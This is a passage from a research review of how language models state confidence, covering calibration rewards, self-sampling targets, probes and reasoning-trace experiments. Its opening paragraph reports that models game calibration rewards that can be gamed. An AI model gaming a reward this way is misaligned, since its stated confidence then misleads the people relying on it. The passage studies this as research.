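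Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, work out more generally which rewards cannot be gamed in this way, and show that models game the others on ordinary question sets. They also compare safe rewards that penalize overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. These rewards are all highest when the model states the true probability, but models tended to err in the direction with the lighter penalty. A trained model's remaining overconfidence can therefore come from unequal penalties in the reward as well as from the model's poor information about itself.

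*ConfTuner* (2025) and *RL-ARC* (2026) develop the squared-error approach in other ways. *ConfTuner* computes the penalty directly from the probabilities the model gives to the possible confidence figures, so it doesn't need reinforcement learning. *RL-ARC* has the model give a confidence figure for its reasoning as well as its answer.

### What calibration rewards have achieved

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, avoid gaming by fixing the answers first and rewarding only the confidence figure. They trained Llama 3 8B on trivia with a logarithmic reward, limited so that no penalty was infinite, and had it state its confidence from 0 to 10:

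| Confidence signal | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.346 | 0.586 |
| Stated confidence after training | 0.023 | 0.859 |
| Token probability | 0.316 | 0.780 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.113 | 0.821 |
| Probe on the activations | 0.019 | 0.817 |

Training left accuracy at 63% but widened the range of Llama's stated confidence, which had mostly been 8 or above. Bani-Harouni and colleagues conclude that the model's internal state already held information about whether its answers were true, and that training enabled the model to express it.

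The table is consistent with this, but the trained figures also separate right answers from wrong ones better than sampling agreement does. A model that only reported how much its answers vary should not be able to do that, apart from sampling noise, so Llama must also use something else. It may have a better internal signal, or it may have learned from thousands of graded answers which sorts of trivia question it gets wrong. An outsider could learn the same thing from those graded answers.

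Results on new kinds of questions help a little to decide between these explanations. After training only on trivia, Llama's AUROC rose from 0.508 to 0.665 on medical exam questions and from 0.543 to 0.639 on commonsense questions. The probe, also trained on trivia, reached only 0.551 and 0.537. Llama had therefore learned something more general than a list of difficult trivia topics, although it lost much of the advantage it had on trivia. Its calibration error on the commonsense questions did not improve (0.282 before and 0.293 after).

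Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to reason, answer and state its confidence in one response. Their main question set, HotpotQA, requires combining facts from two paragraphs, which they mixed with irrelevant paragraphs. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.37 after training with an ordinary reward for correct answers and 0.03 after training with the calibration reward. Accuracy was similar, at 63.0% with the ordinary reward and 62.1% with the calibration reward. On six other question sets, the average ECE was 0.40 before training, 0.46 with the ordinary reward and 0.21 with the calibration reward.

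However, much of the uncertainty in this version of HotpotQA is visible in the text. The researchers removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. Any careful reader can see that the passage about a particular person is missing and lower their confidence.

The researchers also trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B as an outside judge. It read each question and the solution from the model trained with the ordinary reward, then predicted whether the answer was right. On HotpotQA, the judge's predictions had an AUROC of 0.66, nearly the same as the 0.69 for the confidence stated by the model trained with the calibration reward. On mathematics, the judge scored 0.78 and that model scored 0.67, but the model did about as well as the judge when the researchers first trained it on examples of how to analyze its uncertainty.

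The judge did worse on new question sets, with an AUROC of 0.58 when trained on HotpotQA, while stated confidence reached 0.68. Damani and colleagues suggest that a model judging its own solution can use its internal representations of the solving process, which would be a form of privileged access. But the two AUROCs are for answers from different models, and the judge learned from a fixed set of solutions, while the other model had to keep adjusting its confidence as its answers improved. Training the judge with the same reward, on the same changing answers, would be a fairer comparison.

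The trained model's confidence figures also aren't always consistent with each other. If a model gives different answers to a question on different runs and only one can be right, its average confidence levels for those answers should add up to no more than 100%. On HotpotQA the totals were close to 100%, but on unfamiliar question sets they were often higher.

### Training a model on its own samples

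Ulmer and colleagues list token probability, P(True) and sampling agreement among the targets that researchers have used to train stated confidence. Bani-Harouni and colleagues object that a model trained this way can be no better than the estimate it copies. That is a good objection for someone who wants to know which answers to check, but a faithful report of the model's own uncertainty has to copy the estimate, including its errors. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, an accurate report of its sampling agreement is 100%.

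Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, compare training on a model's own samples with training on correctness. They sampled several answers to each question from Qwen2.5-7B and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. They converted this spread into a probability of error using a simple formula with two constants fitted to graded answers. The formula kept the questions in the same order, so the training target still ranks them by how much Qwen's answers vary.

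They then showed Qwen a question and one of its answers, had it reason about its uncertainty, and rewarded it for stating a figure close to the target. A second version of the model got a squared-error reward for correctness instead. The last column gives the rank correlation between stated uncertainty and the measured spread:

| Training | ECE on trivia | AUROC on trivia | Correlation with own spread |
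|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.420 | 0.519 | 0.03 |
| None, with written reasoning | 0.342 | 0.662 | 0.17 |
| On correctness | 0.157 | 0.834 | 0.52 |
| On own spread | 0.072 | 0.815 | 0.67 |

Training on correctness raised the correlation to 0.52, although the reward did not take into account the spread of Qwen's answers. Perhaps Qwen learned to use an internal signal of its uncertainty because this helped it predict errors. But correctness and spread also both depend on how obscure a question is, so a model that learned to judge obscurity would show a similar increase in the correlation.

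Training directly on the spread raised the correlation further but lowered AUROC slightly. We would expect this if training on the spread pulls the model towards its own variability and training on correctness pulls it towards the truth. The difference is modest and comes from one model. Jenane and colleagues put more weight on calibration, where training on the spread did much better, especially on school mathematics (an ECE of 0.032 against 0.333). But the two versions had almost the same AUROC there (0.667 and 0.669), so the difference in ECE mostly reflects how high their stated confidence was overall. A squared-error reward should lead to good calibration on familiar questions, so an ECE of 0.157 on trivia suggests that training on correctness had not reached its optimum.

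*SAGE* (2026) also derives its targets from groups of a model's sampled responses. It first teaches small Qwen2.5 models the required answer format, then trains their stated uncertainty.

### A failed experiment and its rescue

Jon-Paul Cacioli, an independent researcher, had less success at first. For *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, he preregistered a plan to train Gemma 3 4B on its own samples. Gemma answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and the number of right answers set the target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. To avoid teaching Gemma wrong answers, he planned to train it only on questions where its most frequent answer was right.

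The training failed. AUROC on new trivia questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy from 57% to 50%. Cacioli traced the failure to the filter, which had removed 893 questions, most of them with a target of 5%. Nearly all the remaining targets were high, so Gemma could fit them by stating high confidence every time.

He then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the registered plan. AUROC rose to 0.774, higher than the 0.701 he got from the spread of Gemma's probabilities for the first token of its answer. Accuracy again fell to 50%, so training had changed the answers as well as the confidence in them. Gemma now stated either 5% or 95% almost every time. It was right 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% of the time when it stated 95%. This pattern came from the training targets, because Gemma had got 85% of the training questions either right all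 ten times or wrong all ten times.

As a control, Cacioli trained another copy of Gemma with the same targets shuffled among the questions. Its AUROC was 0.501, so learning the format was not enough to produce the improvement. But shuffling also removes any link between the targets and the wording of the questions, so the control can't show whether Gemma used that wording or an internal signal. Cacioli acknowledges that Gemma may have learned surface features of questions it always gets right or wrong.

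Gemma was learning its success rate on each question, much as models do when they train on P(IK), rather than sampling agreement in the usual sense, despite the paper's title. If Gemma gave the same wrong answer ten times, agreement would be 100% but the target would be 5%. This also weakens Cacioli's comparison with the ten samples themselves, which had an AUROC of 0.999. Counting the right answers among the samples requires already knowing which answer is right, so it is misleading to describe Gemma's 0.774 as recovering most of an uncertainty signal.

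### Whether training uses a signal that was already there

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, examined a model's internals before and after confidence training. They gave a reward of 2*q* − *q*² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. Since 2*q* − *q*² equals 1 − (1 − *q*)², this is the same reward Damani and colleagues used.

On factual questions, training lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy hardly changed (34.5% before and 35.8% after). A model that stated 36% confidence in every answer would have a Brier score of about 0.230, so the trained model had learned to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones on average, not just to sound less sure. The share of wrong answers in which the model stated more than 70% confidence fell from 89% to 4%.

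The researchers then examined the activations at the point where the model writes its confidence figure. They used the logit lens, which shows what the model would output if a given layer were its last. In the original model, the late layers favored high figures for right and wrong answers alike. After training, they shifted towards low figures for many wrong answers. The activations also became more neatly ordered from low to high confidence. Elsewhere they stayed very similar to those of the original model, and the model's output probabilities changed most at the confidence figure.

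Guo and colleagues conclude that training sharpens a confidence structure that the pretrained model already has. Activations changed little, which supports the idea that training mostly altered how the model converts existing information into a confidence figure. The similarity measure can detect larger changes, as it did in the late layers when the researchers trained a model to insert a marker of uncertainty into its reasoning. But these results don't show whether the existing information is about the model's own uncertainty or about how obscure the question is.

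Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, found that training a classifier on a model's unchanged last-layer activations is often not enough to estimate well whether its answers are right. The classifier beat untrained methods on multiple-choice questions, but good performance on questions without answer options required adjusting the network too. Training on about 1,000 graded examples was enough to outperform the untrained methods.

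This may mean that training has to build part of the confidence signal, or that the signal exists but isn't easy to read from the last layer. Cacioli's probes on Gemma before training give some support to the second explanation, since the best one used a middle layer and reached an AUROC of 0.837, compared with 0.805 for the last layer.

### Training one model on another's uncertainty

Researchers can test whether training teaches a model to read its own states by giving a second model the same training. Kapoor and colleagues did this and found that capable models readily learn to estimate whether another model's answers are right, without access to that model's activations. They contrast this with the suggestion by Kadavath and colleagues that estimating uncertainty is linked to self-knowledge. If a second model can learn the task equally well, a model doesn't need self-knowledge to succeed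 at it.

However, knowing who makes the B58 bus helps a second model recognize that "BMW" is wrong, but doesn't help it predict that Gemma gives this answer about three quarters of the time. Training both models to predict the spread of Gemma's answers would therefore remove most of the advantage of knowing the correct one. Binder and colleagues came close to this by training models to predict properties of short responses, but they used only the most probable responses, not how often each response occurred.

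Jenane and colleagues' experiment would be easy to extend in this way, because their targets exist before training starts. Researchers could train a different model of similar ability on Qwen's targets, with the same questions and answers, and compare its predictions with Qwen's on new questions. If the other model also reached a correlation of about 0.67, public cues would be enough to explain what Qwen had learned. If it fell well short, Qwen would probably be using information about itself. Training Qwen on the other model's targets as well would show whether one of them is the better learner. Published work on confidence training seems to lack this control.

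## Confidence inferred from a model's own chain of thought

A model that writes out a chain of thought before it answers can base its stated confidence on that text, as any other reader could, or on activations that the text doesn't show. Suppose its chain of thought about the B58 bus weighs Volvo against BMW, and it answers "BMW" with 60% confidence. It could have based the 60% on the written comparison or on activations that reflect how narrowly it preferred "BMW".

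A fresh copy of the model computes the same activations when it reads the same text, so it could infer confidence from either the chain of thought or those activations, whereas a different model would have only the chain of thought.

### Whether reasoning improves stated confidence

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning models built on the same base networks, all with about 32 billion parameters. The models answered questions from six sets and chose one of ten confidence levels. In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every measure of confidence.

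Higher accuracy doesn't explain the whole difference. On one set of factual questions, GLM-Z1 was right less often than its non-reasoning counterpart (57% against 64%) but had a lower calibration error (ECE of 0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643). In other pairs, most of the gain was in calibration. On trivia, for example, R1-Distill-Qwen had a much lower ECE than its non-reasoning counterpart (0.042 against 0.129) but only a slightly higher AUROC (0.782 against 0.769). The non-reasoning model put more than 80% of its answers in the 85% and 95% confidence bins, while R1-Distill-Qwen used more of the scale.

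Non-reasoning models can get much of this benefit without further training. Yoon and colleagues gave GLM-4 three of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning traces as examples in its prompt, and it then reasoned in the same style. Its AUROC on trivia rose from 0.631 to 0.796 and its ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029, while its accuracy hardly changed. The written reasoning itself therefore seems to matter, not only the training that usually produces it.

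A May 2025 experiment with DeepSeek R1-32B suggests why long reasoning can make a model's stated confidence more informative. Without long reasoning, the model's stated confidence predicted its errors less well than semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. The researchers suspected this was because sampling uses more computation and so explores more of the answers the model might give. When they forced the model to write a long chain of thought before its final answer, its stated confidence became much more informative, even on simple factual questions that normally need no reasoning. They concluded that stated confidence is trustworthy only after the model has explored the alternatives in this way.

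On this view, a single long trace shows some of the variability that sampling several responses would reveal, as when a model considers BMW, then Volvo, then BMW again. But the alternatives in a trace are not independent samples, because each one is influenced by those before it. If the model settles on BMW early, the rest of the trace may only justify that answer.

Calibration did not reliably improve when Yoon and colleagues made models continue reasoning by adding "Wait," to the end of finished traces. This is compatible with the DeepSeek result, since a long trace helps a model that has written nothing more than one that has already considered the alternatives.

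Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, found that extra reasoning can worsen calibration. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high levels of reasoning. On GPQA, which tests graduate-level science, accuracy rose by 10.8% from the lowest level to the highest, and expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, which tests factual recall, the models became more confident but only slightly more accurate, and ECE rose by much more than accuracy did.

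The clearest evidence comes from questions that the models got wrong at all three levels. Accuracy on these is zero, so the ECE equals the average stated confidence, which rose by seven percentage points for o3-mini and two for Claude. Mei and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning reinforces a mistaken line of thought. A model that judged its answer by reading the trace could easily make this error, because a longer argument for BMW looks like more evidence for BMW. The result doesn't establish that the models judge their answers this way, since more reasoning also changes the activations. The models are from early 2025, and later ones may respond differently.

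### Removing parts of the trace

If a model infers its confidence from its reasoning trace, changing the trace should change the confidence. Yoon and colleagues first tested this by giving each model the first 0%, 10%, 20% and so on of its own trace, ending the reasoning there, and asking for an answer and a confidence level. They used factual questions because accuracy on them stays fairly stable when the reasoning stops early. The reasoning models' confidence became steadily more accurate as they saw more of the trace. Non-reasoning models generally showed no such trend, and the confidence of some became less accurate.

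Next, they removed particular kinds of content from R1-Distill-Qwen's traces. For two of the edits, GPT-4.1 rewrote the traces, either taking out hedges such as "maybe" or keeping only the steps that directly supported the final answer:

| Trace given to the model | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
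| Without the passage about confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without hedges | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Accuracy varied little between the edited versions, so the text of the trace affects stated confidence. Removing alternatives and backtracking worsened calibration the most, making it about as poor as with no trace. Removing the passage in which the model explicitly assessed its confidence made little difference.

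Removing hedges made the model more overconfident but better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, it then stated a confidence of either 95% or 65% almost every time, and most of the answers at 95% were right. The hedges may therefore have set the general level of confidence while adding noise to the ranking of answers. But GPT-4.1 knows a lot of trivia and might have written more assured text where it agreed with the answer, so some of the gain in AUROC could reflect GPT-4.1's knowledge.

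The fourth row is the most relevant to the second route. These traces contain an argument for one answer and no visible rival answer, yet AUROC was 0.734 and 0.728, higher than with no trace. The model may have used activations that reflect its own uncertainty. It may also have judged how convincing the remaining argument was, which any reader could do. Giving the same edited traces to a different model would help decide between these explanations, but Yoon and colleagues did not do this.

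### Trace length as a cue

Length is the simplest feature a reader can take from a trace. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) treated shorter traces as more confident and used AUROC to measure how well length separated right answers from wrong ones. They tested six reasoning models derived from Qwen2.5, four with 32 billion parameters and two with seven billion. Averaged over ten question sets and three ways of asking for confidence, the AUROC for length was within 0.02 or 0.03 of that for stated confidence.

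Stated confidence and trace length also complemented each other. Devic and colleagues standardized both to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then added them so that a longer trace lowered the score. For the larger models, this combined score beat either signal alone in 110 of 120 cases. Among answers with the same stated confidence, length still helped predict which were right. A model that made full use of its trace would already have taken length into account, so these models were not using all the evidence visible in their traces.

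Length could simply reflect how hard the question is. Devic and colleagues used GPT-4o's ratings to sort 10,000 mathematics problems into difficulty levels, and found that length and stated confidence both still did better than chance within each level. *ShorterBetter* (2025) offers a tighter control because it compares answers to the same problem, so the problem's difficulty can't explain a difference in length. It had two small DeepSeek models answer 150 mathematics problems ten times each and kept the problems with both right and wrong answers. Wrong answers were longer by about 5,500 tokens on average for one model and 5,900 for the other.

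Another possible explanation is the way GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers often use to train reasoning, handles length. It divides the reward signal for each response by the response's length, so long wrong answers are penalized less per token. Devic and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with this algorithm and with a version that omits the division. Training without the division still raised the average AUROC for length from 0.558 to 0.591, but it lowered the AUROC for stated confidence from 0.618 to 0.569. Training a model to reason therefore does not always make its stated confidence more informative.

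Devic and colleagues argue that length becomes informative only after reasoning training. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) disputes this. On a set of competition mathematics problems, length had an average AUROC of 0.872 for reasoning models and 0.878 for non-reasoning ones, and the best score came from Gemma 3 27B, a non-reasoning model. The preregistered prediction was the opposite. The paper's explanation is that length is informative wherever the task makes responses vary in length. Non-reasoning models tend to answer trivia briefly, which would explain why Devic and colleagues saw little signal in the non-reasoning models they tested.

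Length also transfers poorly between benchmarks. In all eight models that *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* tested, length's AUROC fell by 0.079 to 0.220 on a benchmark other than the one the researchers had fitted it to. *U-Space* (2026) found that the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one on four benchmarks, but that the lengths of right and wrong traces overlapped too much for length to be a reliable guide to any single answer.

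In these results, long traces go with wrong answers, yet Mei and colleagues found that models stated higher confidence in their wrong answers when they reasoned for longer. The difference may be due to why the traces were long. A model may keep reasoning because it hasn't settled on an answer, but when a user sets a higher level of reasoning, much of the extra length comes from that setting. A model that took length as a sign of doubt should still have become less confident at the higher levels, so the overconfidence suggests that o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not rely much on length.

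### What a second reader recovers from the trace

The experiment with DeepSeek R1-32B also tested the first route directly. A separate model saw only the chain of thought and estimated confidence from it. Its estimates were very similar to DeepSeek's own. The researchers inferred that DeepSeek's stated confidence might be merely a statistic of the alternatives that came up during its reasoning.

This is strong evidence that the trace contains most of the information in the stated confidence. It is weaker evidence that DeepSeek got its figure by reading the trace, because the same internal uncertainty could have produced both. The trace may also have stated the confidence in words. If a trace ends with "I'm fairly sure it's BMW", a reader can estimate about 80% without a list of alternatives. Removing such sentences before the reader sees the trace would show how much the reader's estimate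 depends on them.

Even when a reader's estimates closely match the model's stated confidence, the remaining differences may reflect information that is not in the written reasoning. Suppose that the reader gives 80% to each of 200 answers, while the model states 90% for half of them and 70% for the other half. If 88 of the first hundred and 72 of the second are right, the model's stated confidence reflects information that the reader missed. If 80 of each hundred are right, the differences are noise. The comparison is fair only if the reader is as good as the model at answering the questions and at judging written reasoning.

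Damani and colleagues' outside judge comes closer to such a comparison. It started from the same base model as a calibration-trained model. On questions like those it had trained on, the judge predicted correctness about as well as the calibration-trained model's stated confidence did, though the two were assessing different answers.

Mei and colleagues also used a second reader, in their case a fresh instance of the model that had written the trace. They asked it to rate the original answer, using either a neutral prompt or one that told it to look for flaws. The prompt to look for flaws improved the calibration of DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, especially on SimpleQA. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident under the same prompt, and the share of its confidence ratings between 90% and 95% nearly doubled.

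A fresh instance could use either route, so its success or failure can't distinguish between them. Asking a model to find flaws may also simply lower every confidence figure it gives. Mei and colleagues measured calibration error but not AUROC, so the improvement doesn't necessarily mean that the models got better at spotting errors.

Software can also estimate confidence from a trace without judging whether its argument is sound. *SELFDOUBT* proposes a score based on how much of the doubt in a trace the model offsets with explicit checking. A trace with five "maybe"s and no checks would count as uncertain. The method uses only text, so it works with commercial models that show their reasoning but not the probabilities of its tokens.

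### Confidence along the trace in Magistral

In models that answer without reasoning, the activation at the newline after the answer helps set the stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether this also holds for Magistral Small, Mistral's 24-billion-parameter reasoning model. Magistral reasoned about trivia questions in up to 1,024 tokens. In a second prompt, the researchers gave it the question, its full reasoning trace and its answer, and asked for a confidence phrase with no further reasoning. Magistral chose "Almost certain" about 92% of the time, which left few low ratings to study.

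The researchers repeated their patching test, but hid the question, the trace and the answer before restoring the newline's original activation. Restoring it recovered a substantial part of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token's activation had no effect. Swapping in the newline's activation from another question moved the rating towards that question's rating, mostly when a high-confidence activation replaced a low-confidence one.

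But in Magistral, replacing the newline's activation with an average, while leaving everything else intact, had no more effect than doing the same at the control token. In Gemma, this intervention disrupted some of the ratings. Magistral's newline therefore holds enough information to influence confidence, but the model doesn't need that information to produce its ratings.

Kumaran and colleagues trained probes to predict the confidence rating from activations at ten points along the trace. The predictions improved as the trace went on, and at its last token they were about as good as those from the newline's activation. This suggests that the network can get similar information from the trace tokens when the newline's activation is missing.

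The experiment shows that confidence is located in more than one place in a reasoning model, but not whether the information is private to the model. Magistral's activations would become more informative along the trace whether the model kept a running estimate of its own uncertainty or just summarized the text, which contains more evidence about the answer as it goes on. A probe on a different model that reads the same traces could help distinguish these explanations. If it predicted Magistral's ratings equally well, a summary of the text would be enough to explain them.

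### How internal doubt gets into the text

The two routes are not fully independent, because a model's internal state also shapes what it writes. Kumaran and colleagues point out that a decision to backtrack must depend on signals inside the network, since no earlier word in the trace makes that decision. If uncertainty about BMW makes the network more likely to write "wait", the doubt starts in the activations and then becomes visible to anyone who reads the trace.

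Devic and colleagues found evidence of this in what they call forking tokens, such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps", where the network typically spreads its probability over many possible continuations. In the two reasoning models they examined, the number of forking tokens rose closely with trace length, with a median rank correlation well above 0.8.

For OpenThinker2-32B, the number of forking tokens in a trace predicted correctness with an average AUROC of 0.738, compared with 0.744 for the probability that the model gave to the text it wrote. Someone who can't see the model's probabilities can therefore do almost as well with a list of 50 words, though the researchers had to measure the model's entropy to make that list. Counting a single word, often "maybe", reached 0.724, but choosing the best word for each question set afterwards raised this figure.

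*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compared hedging in right and wrong traces, controlling for length and for the individual problem. On a set of abstract puzzles, wrong traces had about 0.4 more hedges per 1,000 characters than right ones, so length alone does not explain the hedging. On a second task, the difference pointed the same way but was not statistically significant.

*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) tracks a model's uncertainty from token to token and summarizes how it changes, for example how steeply it falls. It reports that, for five models on mathematical and logical problems, these summaries predicted whether the final answer was right with an AUROC of up to 0.807. Someone who sees only the text does not have these values but can partly infer them from words such as "maybe".

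A model's stated confidence can depend on its own uncertainty even when an outsider can infer the same figure from the trace, which complicates any conclusion from a reader test. In such cases, the uncertainty arose inside the model, which then expressed it in the trace before stating its confidence. Researchers can deliberately strengthen this effect through training, as Guo and colleagues did when they trained a model to insert a marker of uncertainty into its reasoning.

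### Tests that could separate the routes

The tests differ in what they change and in how far researchers have taken them:

| Test | Expected if confidence comes from the text | Expected if it comes from private activations | Run so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten or edit the trace | Confidence follows the edits | Confidence still reflects the model's own uncertainty | Yes, by Yoon and colleagues |
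| Lengthen the trace without adding information | Confidence changes if length is a cue | Confidence stays about the same | *U-Space*, for other measures of uncertainty |
| Swap in another model's trace with the same answer | Confidence follows the new trace | Confidence stays near its original level | Apparently not |
| Have a different model read the trace | The reader's estimates are as good as the model's | The model's estimates are better | In part, with DeepSeek R1-32B |

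In the lengthening test, *U-Space* kept the question and answer fixed and made the model process a longer trace that should not have changed its certainty. The uncertainty measures it tested changed with the extra length, and two kinds of measure moved in opposite directions because they combine token information differently. Researchers could use the same design to test stated confidence.

Swapping traces is the most direct test of whether the text or the model matters more to stated confidence. Suppose Gemma and Llama both answer "BMW", but Gemma's trace is hesitant and Llama's is assured. Researchers would give Gemma the question, Llama's trace and the shared answer, and ask for its confidence. If Gemma's confidence rose to the level Llama's trace suggests, that would be evidence that the text matters more. Gemma might also react to the unfamiliar style, since models can give different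 confidence to their own text and to someone else's. Researchers could control for this by paraphrasing Gemma's own trace in Llama's style.

To test whether a model has information about its uncertainty that isn't in its chain of thought, researchers would need traces that express equal confidence but come from questions on which the model's sampled answers vary by different amounts. The traces from which Yoon and colleagues removed alternatives and backtracking would be a good starting point. If the model's stated confidence still tracked how much its answers varied, and an equally capable reader's estimates did not, the difference would have to come from something that isn't in the trace.
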